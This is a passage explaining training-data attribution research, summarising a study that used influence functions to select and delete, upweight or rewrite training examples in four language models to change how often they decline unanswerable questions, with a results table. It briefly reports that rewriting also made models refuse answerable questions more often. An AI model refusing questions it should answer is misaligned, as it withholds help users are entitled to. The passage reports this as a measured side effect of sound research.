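Retraining can also test whether gradient estimates select the right examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* did this with four general language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, not with translation models. It studied how training examples affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. The researchers used influence functions to select, from 64,000 training examples, the 1,600 predicted to strengthen this behaviour most and the 1,600 predicted to weaken it most. They then retrained each model after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses while keeping the questions.

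Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses with refusals worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Strengthening" examples rewritten | "Weakening" examples rewritten |
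|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models also refused more questions they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the researchers rewrote the "weakening" examples. But the gains were largest for the kinds of unanswerable questions the influence scores were based on, so the models had not simply learnt to refuse everything.

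An influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, and in this test those predictions were mostly wrong. The success of rewriting supports the claim that the scores find questions where a new response has a large effect, but it doesn't show that the original responses had taught the behaviour. Similarly, if developers of a translation model replaced *treaty* with *contract* in the highest-scoring pairs and the error disappeared, the corrections might have worked even if those pairs hadn't caused the error. Developers could delete the high-scoring pairs to test whether they were the cause, and correct the same number of random pairs containing *Vertrag* to see whether the scores had helped.
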